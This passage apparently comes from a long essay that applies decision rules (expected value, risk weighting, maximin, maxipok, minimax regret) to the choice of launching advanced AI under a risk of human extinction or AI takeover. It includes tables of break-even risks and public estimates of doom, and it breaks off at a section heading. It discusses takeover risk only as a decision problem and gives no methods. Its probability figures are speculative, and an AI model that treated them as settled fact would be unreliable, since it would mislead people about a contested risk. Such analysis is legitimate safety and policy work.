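Baker presents the problem as a dilemma. If R gives every probability above zero some weight, fanaticism remains. If R rounds tiny probabilities down to zero, the objections to ignoring them apply. One objection is that a person may treat a near-certain penny that carries a tiny chance of doom as a free penny. With a cut-off of one in 100,000, a launch with a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone would count as perfectly safe.

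### When the expected value of the future is undefined

A different argument for risk aversion on the impersonal view is that expected value may give no answer at all. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, illustrates the problem with the Pasadena game. It pays 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on, with gains and losses alternating. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, whose terms can be reordered to give any total, so the game has no expected value.

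Wilkinson argues that the expected value of the real future may be undefined. In his model, humanity spreads into isolated settlements, each of which may found new ones or die out. The future's total value depends on how many settlements there are, how long they last, and whether life in them is good or bad. If settlements multiply as fast as they die out, a future 100 times as valuable is only about ten times less likely. Larger and larger good futures then add to the expected value without limit. Terrible futures subtract from it without limit, and infinity minus infinity is undefined. Even a small probability that the model is right makes every expected value undefined, so expected value could not rank saving a child's life above doing nothing.

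A utility function can fix this if it flattens out for very large gains and losses. Wilkinson calls this a surprising argument for risk sensitivity, but it supports caution only about gains. For losses, the same function makes people risk-seeking, so they would rather gamble on a far worse catastrophe than accept a bad one for certain. Buchak's rule with k above 1 doesn't help as it stands, because it adds weight to terrible futures whose total was already infinite. Pettigrew uses that extra weight to argue that the rule can favour hastening extinction. Wilkinson describes a modified version of the rule that weights gains and losses separately, but expects Buchak's supporters to find it ad hoc.

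Wilkinson isn't convinced by the argument either. It seems odd to him that people's attitude to risk should depend on whether the universe allows this kind of growth, and he thinks there are strong independent arguments for risk neutrality in ethics. He instead proposes comparing two options by removing the same small probability from both ends of each one's range of outcomes and taking the difference between the averages of what is left. The ranking depends on the value this difference approaches as the removed probability shrinks toward zero. This method ranks saving the child above doing nothing without requiring risk aversion.

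## What does maximin say, and when is it reasonable?

Someone who follows maximin looks only at the worst outcome of each option. In the example gamble, accepting could leave people with 0 years and refusing leaves them with 40, so a maximin follower refuses. They refuse whether the risk of doom is 50% or one in a trillion, so their break-even risk is zero. A bigger prize doesn't change their choice, because the prize is never the worst outcome.

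The 40 years are an average, but this verdict treats them as certain. For an individual thinking only of their own lifespan, the worst outcome of refusing is dying of a stroke this afternoon, which leaves them as few years as doom would. Maximin then gives them no reason to refuse. It rules out the gamble only for someone considering humanity as a whole, and only if nothing else can kill everyone.

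### When both options can end in extinction

Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might cause human extinction even without AI. If so, both options have a worst outcome of 0, and maximin no longer favours either.

Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* makes this objection to maximin. A collapse in the physical state of empty space could have started in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and might reach Earth at any moment. Since nobody can rule this out, sudden extinction is a possible outcome of every action. Maximin would therefore require people to choose whatever is best if the world is about to end. Bostrom concluded that, under maximin, everyone should start partying, which he considered implausible.

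The objection also applies to safety spending. Suppose a government programme could halve the risk of extinction from AI at the cost of a tenth of everyone's income. If extinction remains possible, the worst case with the programme is extinction after a period of lower income, which is worse than extinction after a period of higher income. Maximin therefore favours spending nothing, even if the programme would cut the risk from 99% to 3%. If the programme could remove every chance of extinction, maximin would favour paying almost any price.

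Bostrom proposed a different rule of thumb, maxipok, which uses probabilities, unlike maximin. As Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) quotes it, people should "maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Suppose successful AI would end all other dangers of extinction, which otherwise come to 0.1% a year, or about 4% over 40 years and 63% over 1,000 years. Under maxipok, someone who looks 40 years ahead should refuse an AI with a 10% risk of doom, while someone who looks 1,000 years ahead should accept it. Bostrom also counts the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, so refusing AI forever might itself be one.

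Maxipok does not distinguish between better and worse acceptable outcomes. Forethought imagines a world government that would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make the future 5% less valuable by reducing diversity and locking in authoritarian control. Maxipok favours this government, although it lowers the expected value of the future from 99% of its full value to 95%.

Could a tie-breaker rescue maximin instead? The economist Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, describes one that Rawls uses to compare societies. If the worst-off person does equally well in both, compare the second-worst-off, then the third, and so on. We can do the same with outcomes by listing the circumstances people might be in:

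| Circumstances | Years if people refuse | Years if they accept and AI can't stop other catastrophes | Years if they accept and AI can stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI would go well, no other catastrophe | 40 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| AI would go well, another catastrophe is coming | 0 | 0 | 1,400 |
| AI would kill everyone, no other catastrophe | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| AI would kill everyone, another catastrophe is coming | 0 | 0 | 0 |

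Each column contains at least two zeros, so the tie-breaker depends on the third-worst result. That result is 40 years if people refuse. If they accept, it is 0 when AI can't stop the other catastrophe and 1,400 when it can. The tie-breaker therefore favours refusing when AI can't stop the catastrophe and accepting when it can, at any risk of doom between 0% and 100%. The rule now gives an answer, but it is no more sensible than before. Bostrom thinks successful AI probably could prevent many other disasters, so on his view the tie-breaker would have people accept a 99.99% risk of doom to guard against a one-in-a-billion risk of an asteroid strike.

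A more natural tie-breaker is to choose the option that makes the shared worst outcome least likely. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, considers a case where drastic climate change would be equally bad under a strict carbon policy and a lax one, but is less likely under the strict one. Buchak's rule can favour the strict policy because it takes that difference into account. But breaking the tie this way requires knowing which option makes the worst outcome less likely, and maximin was appealing partly because it didn't require probabilities.

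### Rawls's conditions and Harsanyi's reply

Rawls defended maximin only for a special kind of choice. He imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing whether they would be rich or poor in it, or even what talents they would have. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, a revised edition of his 1971 book, describes what makes this "unusual rule" plausible:

- **Unknown odds.** The chooser has no reliable way to estimate how likely the outcomes are.
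- **Little to gain.** The chooser cares very little about doing better than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- **An intolerable worst case.** The other options could lead to something the chooser can hardly accept.

The rule is most plausible when all of these hold to a high degree. Rawls also accepts that following it can become irrational as the stakes change. Suppose one option pays either 0 or n, and another pays either 1/n or 1. When n is 2, there is a case for the second, safer option. As n grows, at some point it becomes irrational to keep choosing that option, but maximin always favours it. When n is a million, the chooser gives up a possible million to guarantee at least a millionth.

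Harsanyi thought maximin was a bad rule even for Rawls's special case. In his best-known example, a New Yorker must choose between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. Because the flight might crash, maximin requires taking the dull job, no matter how safe flying is or how good the Chicago job is. Harsanyi called it "extremely irrational" to let behaviour depend entirely on a very unlikely event. He also said that people who took maximin seriously could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

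Harsanyi's example assumes that the New Yorker has no chance of dying soon from any other cause. Without this assumption, the worst outcome would be the same in both cities, because the New Yorker might be run over in Manhattan. Bostrom's objection therefore undermines Harsanyi's examples as well as the case against AI. In real life, maximin usually gives no recommendation, rather than an absurdly cautious one.

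Rawls could also answer that his conditions don't hold for the flight, because the New Yorker can look up the crash rate and cares a lot about the better job. Harsanyi replies to this kind of defence that maximin gives reasonable results only when expected utility would give nearly the same ones. If he is right, maximin does no harm when Rawls's conditions hold, but people could use expected utility in those cases instead.

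The example gamble mostly supports his view. If people really do care little about living longer than 40 more years, because those years already give them 99% of the maximum possible utility, then under expected utility they would refuse any risk of doom above 1%. The two rules differ only on smaller risks, where expected utility looks more reasonable. Under expected utility, people would accept a one-in-a-million chance of doom to gain the last 1% of utility, while under maximin they would refuse.

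Harsanyi's argument is weaker when the odds are unknown, since nobody can calculate expected utility without probabilities. He was a Bayesian, and Bayesians hold that people can always assign probabilities based on their degree of belief. Most of the later dispute is about whether people should do so when the odds are unknown.

### Gardiner and Sunstein on catastrophe

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to defend a precautionary principle, a rule for acting against serious threats before the evidence is conclusive. Critics had complained that such principles would block almost any new technology. Gardiner's "core" version calls for avoiding the worst case only when all of Rawls's conditions hold and the outcomes considered are realistic.

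The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recounts an example from Gardiner. One option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely the shooting is, most people would take the second option. Gardiner thought climate change fitted this pattern because its possible harms were catastrophic and the cost of stabilising emissions was manageable. Other philosophers disputed how well the principle matches ordinary caution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation match it better, and that they can't be ranked on a single scale of strength.

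Sunstein is more sympathetic to maximin than most economists but worries about what people give up by following it. Some critics say that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow it. Sunstein answers that this objection assumes the person knows the odds. Economists such as Milton Friedman have argued that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign, whatever they say they know. Sunstein responds that one could infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices in the same way, even though the dogs don't know the chances of being hit by a car.

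Two objections worry Sunstein more. The first is that nobody needs a special rule to recommend avoiding a catastrophe when doing so costs almost nothing. The second is that when prevention is expensive, a society that tries to eliminate every catastrophe of unknown probability may spend all its money on the first catastrophe and have none left for disasters with a 90% chance of happening. He therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people give up by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly without knowing the odds. His 2020 article *Maximin* adds that new technologies may bring "miracles", which are unlikely but enormous benefits, as well as catastrophes.

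Sunstein says that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. But he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when people can't estimate the chance of catastrophe and waiting for more evidence would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples.

### Does the AI gamble meet the conditions?

The odds are uncertain enough to give maximin some support. Irving puts the risk at about 50%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban, regard doom as almost certain, according to Bostrom. But few people consider every figure from 0% to 100% equally credible, and safety tests could narrow the range. Sunstein notes that unknown odds can become known, which may be a reason to wait for evidence rather than refuse permanently, since a permanent refusal would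 make that evidence useless.

The condition that people have little to gain is the hardest to meet. On Bostrom's figures, people would live 35 times as many years if AI succeeds as they would if they refused it, and they should accept a 90% risk for that even at his highest curvature. On Jones's figures, with a curvature of 2, people in rich countries who care only about wealth come close to meeting the condition. But if AI also halves the death rate, they should accept a 30% risk, which means they have a lot to gain.

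One way to defend the condition is to argue that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports as a suggestion by the economist Jonathan Aldred. On this view, even enormous gains from AI could not outweigh extinction. But the view would also forbid accepting a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction to cure every disease, which brings back Harsanyi's objection.

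The other defence is that people may have little to gain once life is good enough. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people, free from war and unnecessary suffering. It reports the intuition that giving up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of a better future and a 99.9% risk of extinction would never be worth it, however good that future was. That seems right, but people who refuse AI today are guaranteed at most about 40 more years on average, not a utopia. A healthy 25-year-old might be satisfied with that minimum, but someone with terminal cancer has far less time, and it would be strange to tell them that they have little to gain.

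Rawls's own principle of justice is a further problem for opponents of AI because it judges a policy by how well the worst-off people can expect to do under it. If the worst-off are those with a month to live, a launch with even a 99% risk of doom raises their life expectancy from a month to 14 years. Maximin can therefore support refusing the gamble when used to compare outcomes for humanity, but accepting it when used to compare the prospects of individuals.

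Doom is clearly an intolerable worst case. On the person-affecting view, though, refusing AI also ends with the death of everyone now alive, only later. The difference between the two outcomes is much larger on the impersonal view, because refusing, unlike doom, leaves people with descendants.

Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic might answer Bostrom's objection about remote galaxies. Hopster lists other names for such a requirement, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". If people may ignore a collapse of empty space, refusing AI might count as safe after all. But other dangers are harder to dismiss. Many people would call a 4% chance of extinction over 40 years realistic, and a cut-off high enough to exclude it would also exclude a 3% risk from AI. Sunstein also observes that people who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic must know something about its probability.

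The conditions fit a delay better than a permanent refusal. Waiting a year gives up only a small part of what AI could bring, especially on the impersonal view, and may rule out some disastrous designs. But someone who follows maximin will have the same reason to wait the next year, because the risk will still not be zero, so they will never launch, even though each delay seemed to give up little.

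Recent calls for a ban don't always depend on maximin. If doom is almost certain, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, then expected value also favours a ban. Bostrom says others argue that even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation would justify an indefinite moratorium. Under maximin, the size of the chance wouldn't matter, and one in a billion would be enough. Someone who rejects a 10% risk but would accept a much smaller one is weighing risk against benefit, for example by using expected utility with strong risk aversion.

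### When the risk lies somewhere in a range

People with no idea of the odds could instead use minimax regret, a rival to maximin described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between a choice's result and the best result the chooser could have had in the same circumstances. People who refuse AI lose 1,360 years if it would have gone well, while people who accept it lose 40 if it kills everyone. The rule therefore favours accepting AI, however likely it is to kill everyone. On the impersonal view, the rule favours accepting only if AI would more than double the value of the future.

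Another old suggestion is to treat unknown possibilities as equally likely. That makes the risk of doom 50% and gives an average of 700 years, so the chooser accepts. Sunstein calls this assumption arbitrary, and he is partly right. But assuming that we should always be cautious when we don't know the probabilities is just as arbitrary.

In practice people usually have some idea of the odds. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a milder form of maximin for such cases in 1989. The chooser lists every probability they find believable, works out each option's expected utility under each of those probabilities, and scores the option by the lowest result. They pick the option with the highest score.

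Sunstein's example of an urn shows how maximizing the lowest expected value differs from ordinary maximin. The urn holds 250 balls, and someone who draws one wins $1,000 if it is blue and pays $1,000 if it is green. If they know nothing about the mix, the lowest expected value is a loss of $1,000, so they decline to draw. If they learn that at least 150 balls are blue, the lowest expected value becomes 0.6 × $1,000 − 0.4 × $1,000 = $200, so they draw. Under ordinary maximin, they would still decline, because the ball might be green.

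For the example gamble, the lowest expected value of accepting always comes from the highest believable risk:

| Believable risk of doom | Lowest expected years if people accept | Choice under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 0 | Refuse |
| 3% to 99% | 14 | Refuse |
| 3% to 96% | 56 | Accept |
| 3% to 50% | 700 | Accept |

With no information, the rule gives the same answer as maximin. With a range of 3% to 99%, the chooser still refuses, because at a 99% risk they can expect only 14 years. If evidence lowers the top of the range below 97%, they accept. Evidence about the bottom of the range makes no difference, so someone who thinks the risk is between 3% and 99% makes the same choice as someone who thinks it is between 98% and 99%.

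A maximin chooser who also has a curved utility function accepts the gamble only if the top of their range is below the break-even risk for that curve. For someone with Jones's curvature of 2 who expects infinite wealth but no longer life, the break-even risk is about 7%. Most people who worry about AI would find 8% believable, so a maximin chooser with that curve who shares their view would refuse.

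The option to wait changes the result even more. Suppose the risk today is anywhere from 3% to 99%, but the chooser knows that research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. They plan for the 99% case, which in Bostrom's formula means waiting about 16 years and then launching. The plan's expected value is at least about 780 years, compared with 40 for refusing. If the initial risk was actually 3%, waiting lowers life expectancy by about 400 years. So people who would refuse to launch if the only options were now and never may still favour launching later.

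This depends on being sure that research works. If they also think research might make no progress, then in the worst case the risk stays at 99% forever, and they should refuse for good. Under maximin, evidence that safety research reliably reduces risk can matter more than evidence about how high the risk is today.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule also doesn't specify which probabilities are believable. If every serious estimate counts, Yudkowsky and Soares alone can push the top of the range above 97%, and the most pessimistic expert can make the chooser refuse. If the chooser leaves out the most extreme estimates, the same rule leads them to accept. Two people who follow the rule can therefore disagree about AI because they disagree about whom to take seriously.

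This kind of caution is also a response to not knowing the odds, so it disappears once people know them. Suppose someone refuses the gamble because the risk could be anywhere from 3% to 99%, and researchers then prove it is exactly 90%. The person now accepts, because the gamble gives an expected 140 years, although the news is worse than most people would have feared. Someone who uses Buchak's rule with k = 3 would still refuse, since their break-even risk is 69% however well they know the odds. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that giving extra weight to bad outcomes is a better basis for precaution than a dislike of unknown odds. The 90% case supports that view, at least for people who oppose the gamble because everyone might die.

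## How do the rules judge a move from a 99% risk of doom to 3%?

Suppose researchers cut the risk of doom from 99% to 3%. Launching at 99% gives each person 14 years on average, less than the 40 they have if they refuse. Launching at 3% gives them 1,358 years. Someone who goes by expected value therefore refuses before the cut and launches after it. So does anyone else whose break-even risk lies between 3% and 99%, as it does under most of the rules and assumptions discussed so far.

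### When people can still refuse

| Rule and assumptions | Break-even risk | At 99% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, no limit on the prize | Just under 100% | Accept | Accept |
| Expected value, 1,400 years if AI goes well | 97% | Refuse | Accept |
| Mildly curved utility for years of life (γ = 0.26) | 93% | Refuse | Accept |
| Moderate risk weighting (k = 2) | 83% | Refuse | Accept |
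| Jones, infinite wealth and half the death rate, γ = 3 | 27% | Refuse | Accept |
| Jones, infinite wealth only, γ = 2 | 7.1% | Refuse | Accept |
| Jones, infinite wealth only, γ = 3 | 2.6% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Expected value counting future people, if the future without AI is 99% as valuable | 1% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Growiec and Prettner, 30% growth, γ = 1.5 | 0.28% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Maximin | 0% | Refuse | Refuse |

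Some of the refusals at 3% are easily reversed. With Jones's γ of 3, people refuse by less than half a percentage point, and they accept by a wide margin if AI also halves the death rate.

Growiec and Prettner's headline result of 0.28% depends on an odd assumption. Their results fit only if people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum a person needs to survive. That number looks like a rich country's yearly consumption per person in dollars. Under the same formula, people should refuse a 3% risk only if they consume more than about 400 times that minimum.

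The case for refusing AI on behalf of future people is more robust, but at a 3% risk it needs a strong premise. At a 99% risk, people should refuse if the future without AI is worth more than 1% as much as the future with it. Hardly anyone who counts future people would deny that. At 3%, they should refuse only if the future without AI is worth more than 97% as much. Someone who thinks AI would make the long-run future even 10% better should therefore accept.

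If people would refuse AI at both a 99% and a 3% risk of doom, the research that lowered the risk has gained them nothing so far, because they keep their present lives either way. With Jones's γ of 3 and no increase in lifespan, cutting the risk from 99% to 3% has no value on its own, and the benefit begins only when the risk falls below 2.6%. Under maximin, it begins only when the risk reaches zero.

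The table compares only launching now with never launching. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, someone who maximizes expected value and faces a 99% risk should wait about 16 years before launching. At 3% they should launch immediately, because waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls below 19%. In Binder's model, where the aim is to get humanity safely to a good long-term future, people should still wait about 11 years at 3%.

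### When somebody will launch anyway

In a forced gamble, people can't keep the 40 years, so the only question is what a safer launch is worth to them. One way to compare the rules is to ask how many certain years of life a person would value as much as each launch:

| Rule | Launch at 99% | Launch at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 14 years | 1,358 years |
| Mildly curved utility (γ = 0.26) | 2.8 years | 1,344 years |
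| Risk weighting (k = 2) | 0.14 years, or about seven weeks | 1,317 years |
| Steeply curved utility (γ = 2), counting the whole life of a 30-year-old | 0.3 years | 566 years |
| Maximin | 0 years | 0 years |

The move is an enormous improvement under every rule except maximin. Measured in guaranteed years, though, risk-averse people gain less from it than someone who goes by expected value. Everyone considers a launch at 99% risk nearly worthless, but risk-averse people are more bothered by the remaining 3%. The difference is small with the mild curve or with risk weighting, but with the steep curve a 3% risk reduces the value of the prize by more than half.

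These people would also all give up a great deal to get the safer launch. Someone who goes by expected value would give up all but about 14 of the 1,400 years that success brings, and someone with k = 2 would give up all but about eight weeks. The same is true of people who would refuse a 3% risk if they had the choice. If they can't refuse, they have strong reason to prefer 3% to 99%, because it makes their survival 97 times as likely.

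Under maximin, a launch with a 3% risk of doom is no better than one with a 99% risk, because either could kill everyone, so it isn't worth paying even a dollar for the safer one. Expected utility has a similar problem when γ is 1 or more and only future years count, because both launches then have an expected utility of minus infinity.

### Does this refute maximin?

This case refutes maximin as a general rule, because a 96-point cut in the chance that everyone dies is plainly worth more than a dollar. But defenders of maximin rarely defend it for every choice, and they have several replies.

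One option is to add a tie-breaker that compares the next-worst results when the worst are equal. Suppose we list 100 equally likely ways the launch could turn out. The riskier AI kills everyone in 99 of them and the safer one in three. The three worst results are the same for both, but the fourth-worst is 0 years for the riskier AI and 1,400 for the safer one, so the tie-breaker favours the safer one. But if safety costs even a dollar, the worst results are no longer tied and the tie-breaker never applies.

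Maximin undervalues some safety improvements even when nobody knows the odds. This matters because a defender could also point out that Rawls meant the rule for such choices, while here the odds are known to be 99% and 3%. People can know that one AI is safer than another without knowing how dangerous either is. Suppose engineers fix a potentially lethal flaw without creating any new ones, but have no idea how likely it was to kill anyone or how many others remain. The repair is obviously worth a dollar, but under maximin it isn't, as long as some other flaw could still kill everyone.

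The best reply uses another of Rawls's conditions for using maximin, that people care little about doing better than the minimum it guarantees. In a forced gamble that minimum is death, and people care a great deal about doing better than that, so Rawls's account gives them no reason to use maximin here. This reply succeeds, and the condition it relies on was part of Rawls's original account rather than added later to save the rule.

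Maximin offers very little guidance on AI if it applies only when refusing guarantees an acceptable minimum, because a ban might not guarantee one. Bostrom lists ways a pause could fail, such as countries running covert programmes or development moving to states that never signed. Suppose a treaty lowers the chance that anyone launches a deadly AI from 99% to 1%. Under maximin, this improvement counts for nothing because doom is still possible. Campaigners for a ban that would reduce the risk without eliminating it need a rule that takes probabilities into account.

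Gilboa and Schmeidler's milder rule judges a choice by its lowest expected value across the believable risks, and it mostly escapes the objection. If the highest believable risk falls from 99% to 3%, the lowest expected value rises from 14 years to 1,358, just as it does for someone who knows the odds. But research that convinces nearly everyone the risk is 3%, and leaves one credible expert at 99%, has no value under this rule.

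### How likely do people think doom is?

The gap between 99% and 3% is also roughly the gap between two groups who disagree about AI today. Their dispute reached a much larger public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%.

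The estimates below come mostly from that article, from Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), and from Growiec and Prettner, who took theirs from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI. Christiano's estimate comes from a November lecture that Wilkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*.

| Person | Estimate | What it covers | Public position or role |
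|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | Doom | Calls building superintelligence riskier than Russian roulette |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety researcher | Above 95% | Doom | Wants a global ban |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | About 50% | AI takeover, if companies build as fast as they can | Sits on OpenAI's board |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Builds advanced AI |
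| Elon Musk, head of xAI | Up to 20% | Doom | Builds advanced AI |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and AI pioneer | 10–20% | Human extinction | Warns of the danger |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | Human extinction within ten years | Works on making AI safe |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Below 0.01% | Doom | Thinks nuclear holocaust is much likelier |

Larger groups tend to give lower figures than the best-known pessimists. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a century was 5%, and the mean was 14.4%. Among 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk, the median for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, but people who go to such summits already tend to think the danger is serious. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average estimate in March 2026 was a 5% chance of extinction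 or near-extinction by 2100, with about three percentage points of that due to AI. Metaculus users may lean towards optimism because they can't lose points for underestimating the risk if everyone dies.

We can't compare these numbers directly with the break-even risks, because many of them are estimates of something other than doom. Christiano's 50% is the risk that AI takes control, and Bostrom thinks it far from certain that this would kill everyone. If half of all takeovers killed everyone and the rest killed no one, a 50% risk of takeover would mean a 25% risk of doom.

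Many estimates also include the chance that nobody builds transformative AI at all, while the example gamble needs the risk if someone does. Growiec and Prettner show how this works by splitting the overall probability of doom into steps:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Let p₁ be the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes control, p₃ the chance that its goals are bad from the start, and p₄ the chance that good goals later go wrong and nobody can correct them. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, put the risk of doom at 0.38%. Growiec and Prettner match that figure by setting p₁ to 20% and the other three to 10%. The forecasters didn't supply those four probabilities, but if the probabilities are right, the risk once transformative AI arrives is 1.9%, five times as high. Someone with a break-even risk of 1% would accept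 a 0.38% risk but refuse a 1.9% risk.

The estimates are also rough. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess", and the PauseAI list has Hinton at 50%, far above the 10–20% in the table. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific but has no data behind it. That is a good reason not to read much into the difference between 15% and 25%. But people who refuse to estimate the risk still have to decide what to do, and in deciding they will treat the danger as large or small.

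### Where does the disagreement about caution come from?

People who argue about AI in public usually give a probability of doom and a policy. They seldom say how good they think success would be, what they expect to happen if they refuse to take the risk, or what rule they use to decide. We can still test how much each of these matters by changing one at a time.

The probability of doom matters most at the extremes. At 99%, even expected value favours the ban that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want. Bostrom notes that their proposed treaty has no end date, but that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and perhaps with help from genetically engineered geniuses. At a 99% risk, Bostrom's formula also favours waiting, for about 36 years if research removes only 1% of the risk each year, and forever if research makes no progress. Bostrom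 would disagree much less with Yudkowsky and Soares if they all agreed on the risk and on how fast research can reduce it.

At the other end, LeCun's figure is low enough to accept under every rule in the first table except maximin. Between 10% and 90%, the probability matters much less than the public argument suggests. Someone who goes by expected value accepts the example gamble anywhere in that range if the alternative is never taking it. Someone who counts future people, and thinks they would do nearly as well without AI, refuses it throughout the range. If two people share a rule and a view of the stakes, whether the risk is 20% or 60% changes what they should do only if their break-even risk lies between those figures. The probability does affect how long to wait. In Bostrom's basic model, if research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best wait is about three years when the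 risk starts at 25% and nine when it starts at 50%.

Something else, then, must explain why people disagree about a risk of 20%, and it could be the rule. To refuse the example gamble at 20% because of risk weighting alone, a person needs a k of about 16. They would then trade a coin flip between 100 years of life and immediate death for about 13 certain hours of life, which seems absurd. But the same person would accept a risk of up to 4% to double their remaining 40 years, which many people would think quite bold. Since this level of caution looks absurd in one case and sensible in the other, it's hard to say how many people are this risk-averse.

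Whether to accept a 20% risk of doom can also depend on how much people would gain from AI. Someone who goes by expected value accepts only if successful AI would give them more than 50 years of life instead of 40. Someone who expects better software and a few new drugs could reasonably refuse. In Jones's model with γ = 2, people should refuse a 20% risk for infinite wealth alone but accept it if AI also halves the death rate. So two equally risk-averse people who agree on the odds can disagree about AI because only one of them expects it to extend life.

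Axios compares AI to an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, which almost nobody would board. Expected value explains this refusal just as well as strong risk aversion does. A passenger with 40 years left would lose four of them on average and gain only a trip. The flight would be worth the risk only if it added more than about four and a half years to their life, as it might for someone flying to a vital operation. The comparison therefore works only for people who already think that AI offers little, or that humanity has a long and good future without it.

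Among people who put the risk between 10% and 50%, expectations about what will happen if they refuse probably explain more of the disagreement. Coxon and Hubinger both think AI could kill everyone, and Hubinger publicly backed Coxon's warning, yet one left Anthropic and the other stayed. Wilkins asks why researchers like Christiano, if they believe what they say, don't spend every waking hour ripping the wires out of the walls. That would be a good question if the gamble were optional, but in a forced gamble, someone who puts the risk at 50% and can lower it from inside a company has a strong reason to stay.

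Heads of AI companies can make the same argument for building the technology themselves. Suppose a careless rival would launch at a 50% risk and a careful company could launch at 25%. Life expectancy is 700 years if the rival launches and 1,050 if the careful company does, so people should prefer the careful company under every rule except maximin. But the careful company's entry may also speed up the race. If that raises the rival's risk to 60%, the careful company lowers the overall risk only if its chance of launching first is above 29%. Safety researchers who work for such a company and those who never would may disagree only about how likely it is to launch first.

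## What is a small reduction in risk worth?

A single research team or new law might lower the risk of doom from AI by one percentage point, but usually by much less. Suppose somebody will launch the AI anyway, and the risk can fall by exactly one point, either from 99% to 98% or from 3% to 2%. Both cuts give each person an extra 1% chance of 1,400 years of life. Whether they are equally valuable depends on the rule and on how we measure value.

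One measure is sure years, the number of guaranteed years a person would find as good as the launch. Another is the share of the 1,400 years they would give up, if the AI goes well, for the safer launch.

| Rule | Sure years gained, 99% to 98% | Sure years gained, 3% to 2% | Share of prize given up, 99% to 98% | Share of prize given up, 3% to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 14 | 14 | 50% | 1% |
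| Mildly curved utility (γ = 0.26) | 4 | 19 | 61% | 1.4% |
| Risk weighting (k = 2) | 0.4 | 27 | 75% | 2% |
| Steeply curved utility (γ = 2), counting the whole life of a 30-year-old | 0.3 | 144 | 98% | 33% |
| Maximin | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Under expected value, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% is worth 14 guaranteed years, and so is raising it from 97% to 98%. For someone with k = 2, the first is worth about five months and the second 27 years, because that person squares the chance of survival, and the square grows much less between 1% and 2% than between 97% and 98%. With k = 2, a one-point cut in risk is worth more than 14 years when the risk is below about 50%, and less when it is above.

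The last two columns rank the cuts the other way round, because people give up part of the prize only if they survive to receive it. At a 98% risk, someone who promises to give up 700 years loses only 14 years on average, since they survive just 2% of the time. At a 2% risk, someone who promises to give up 14 years loses almost the same amount on average. So someone who goes by expected value gives up about 14 expected years for either cut, even though one promise is 50 times as large as the other.

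Under maximin, the only one-point cut with any value is the one from 1% to zero, which is worth the full 1,400 years.

If people can refuse the gamble, the cut from 99% to 98% is worth nothing under expected value either. Launching at 98% gives an average of 28 years, so they would still refuse and keep their 40. The next cut, to 97%, is worth two years, and each further one-point cut is worth 14. Research that achieves the first cut may still be valuable as a step towards the later ones.

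The option to wait also makes the first reduction in risk less valuable. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 99%, it is best to wait about 16 years before launching. Removing one percentage point today then adds a little under two years to life expectancy, because later research would have removed four fifths of that point before the launch anyway, and about a third of people will die before it. If the risk starts at 3%, it is best to launch at once, so removing a point adds the full 14 years.

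### The dead-anyway effect

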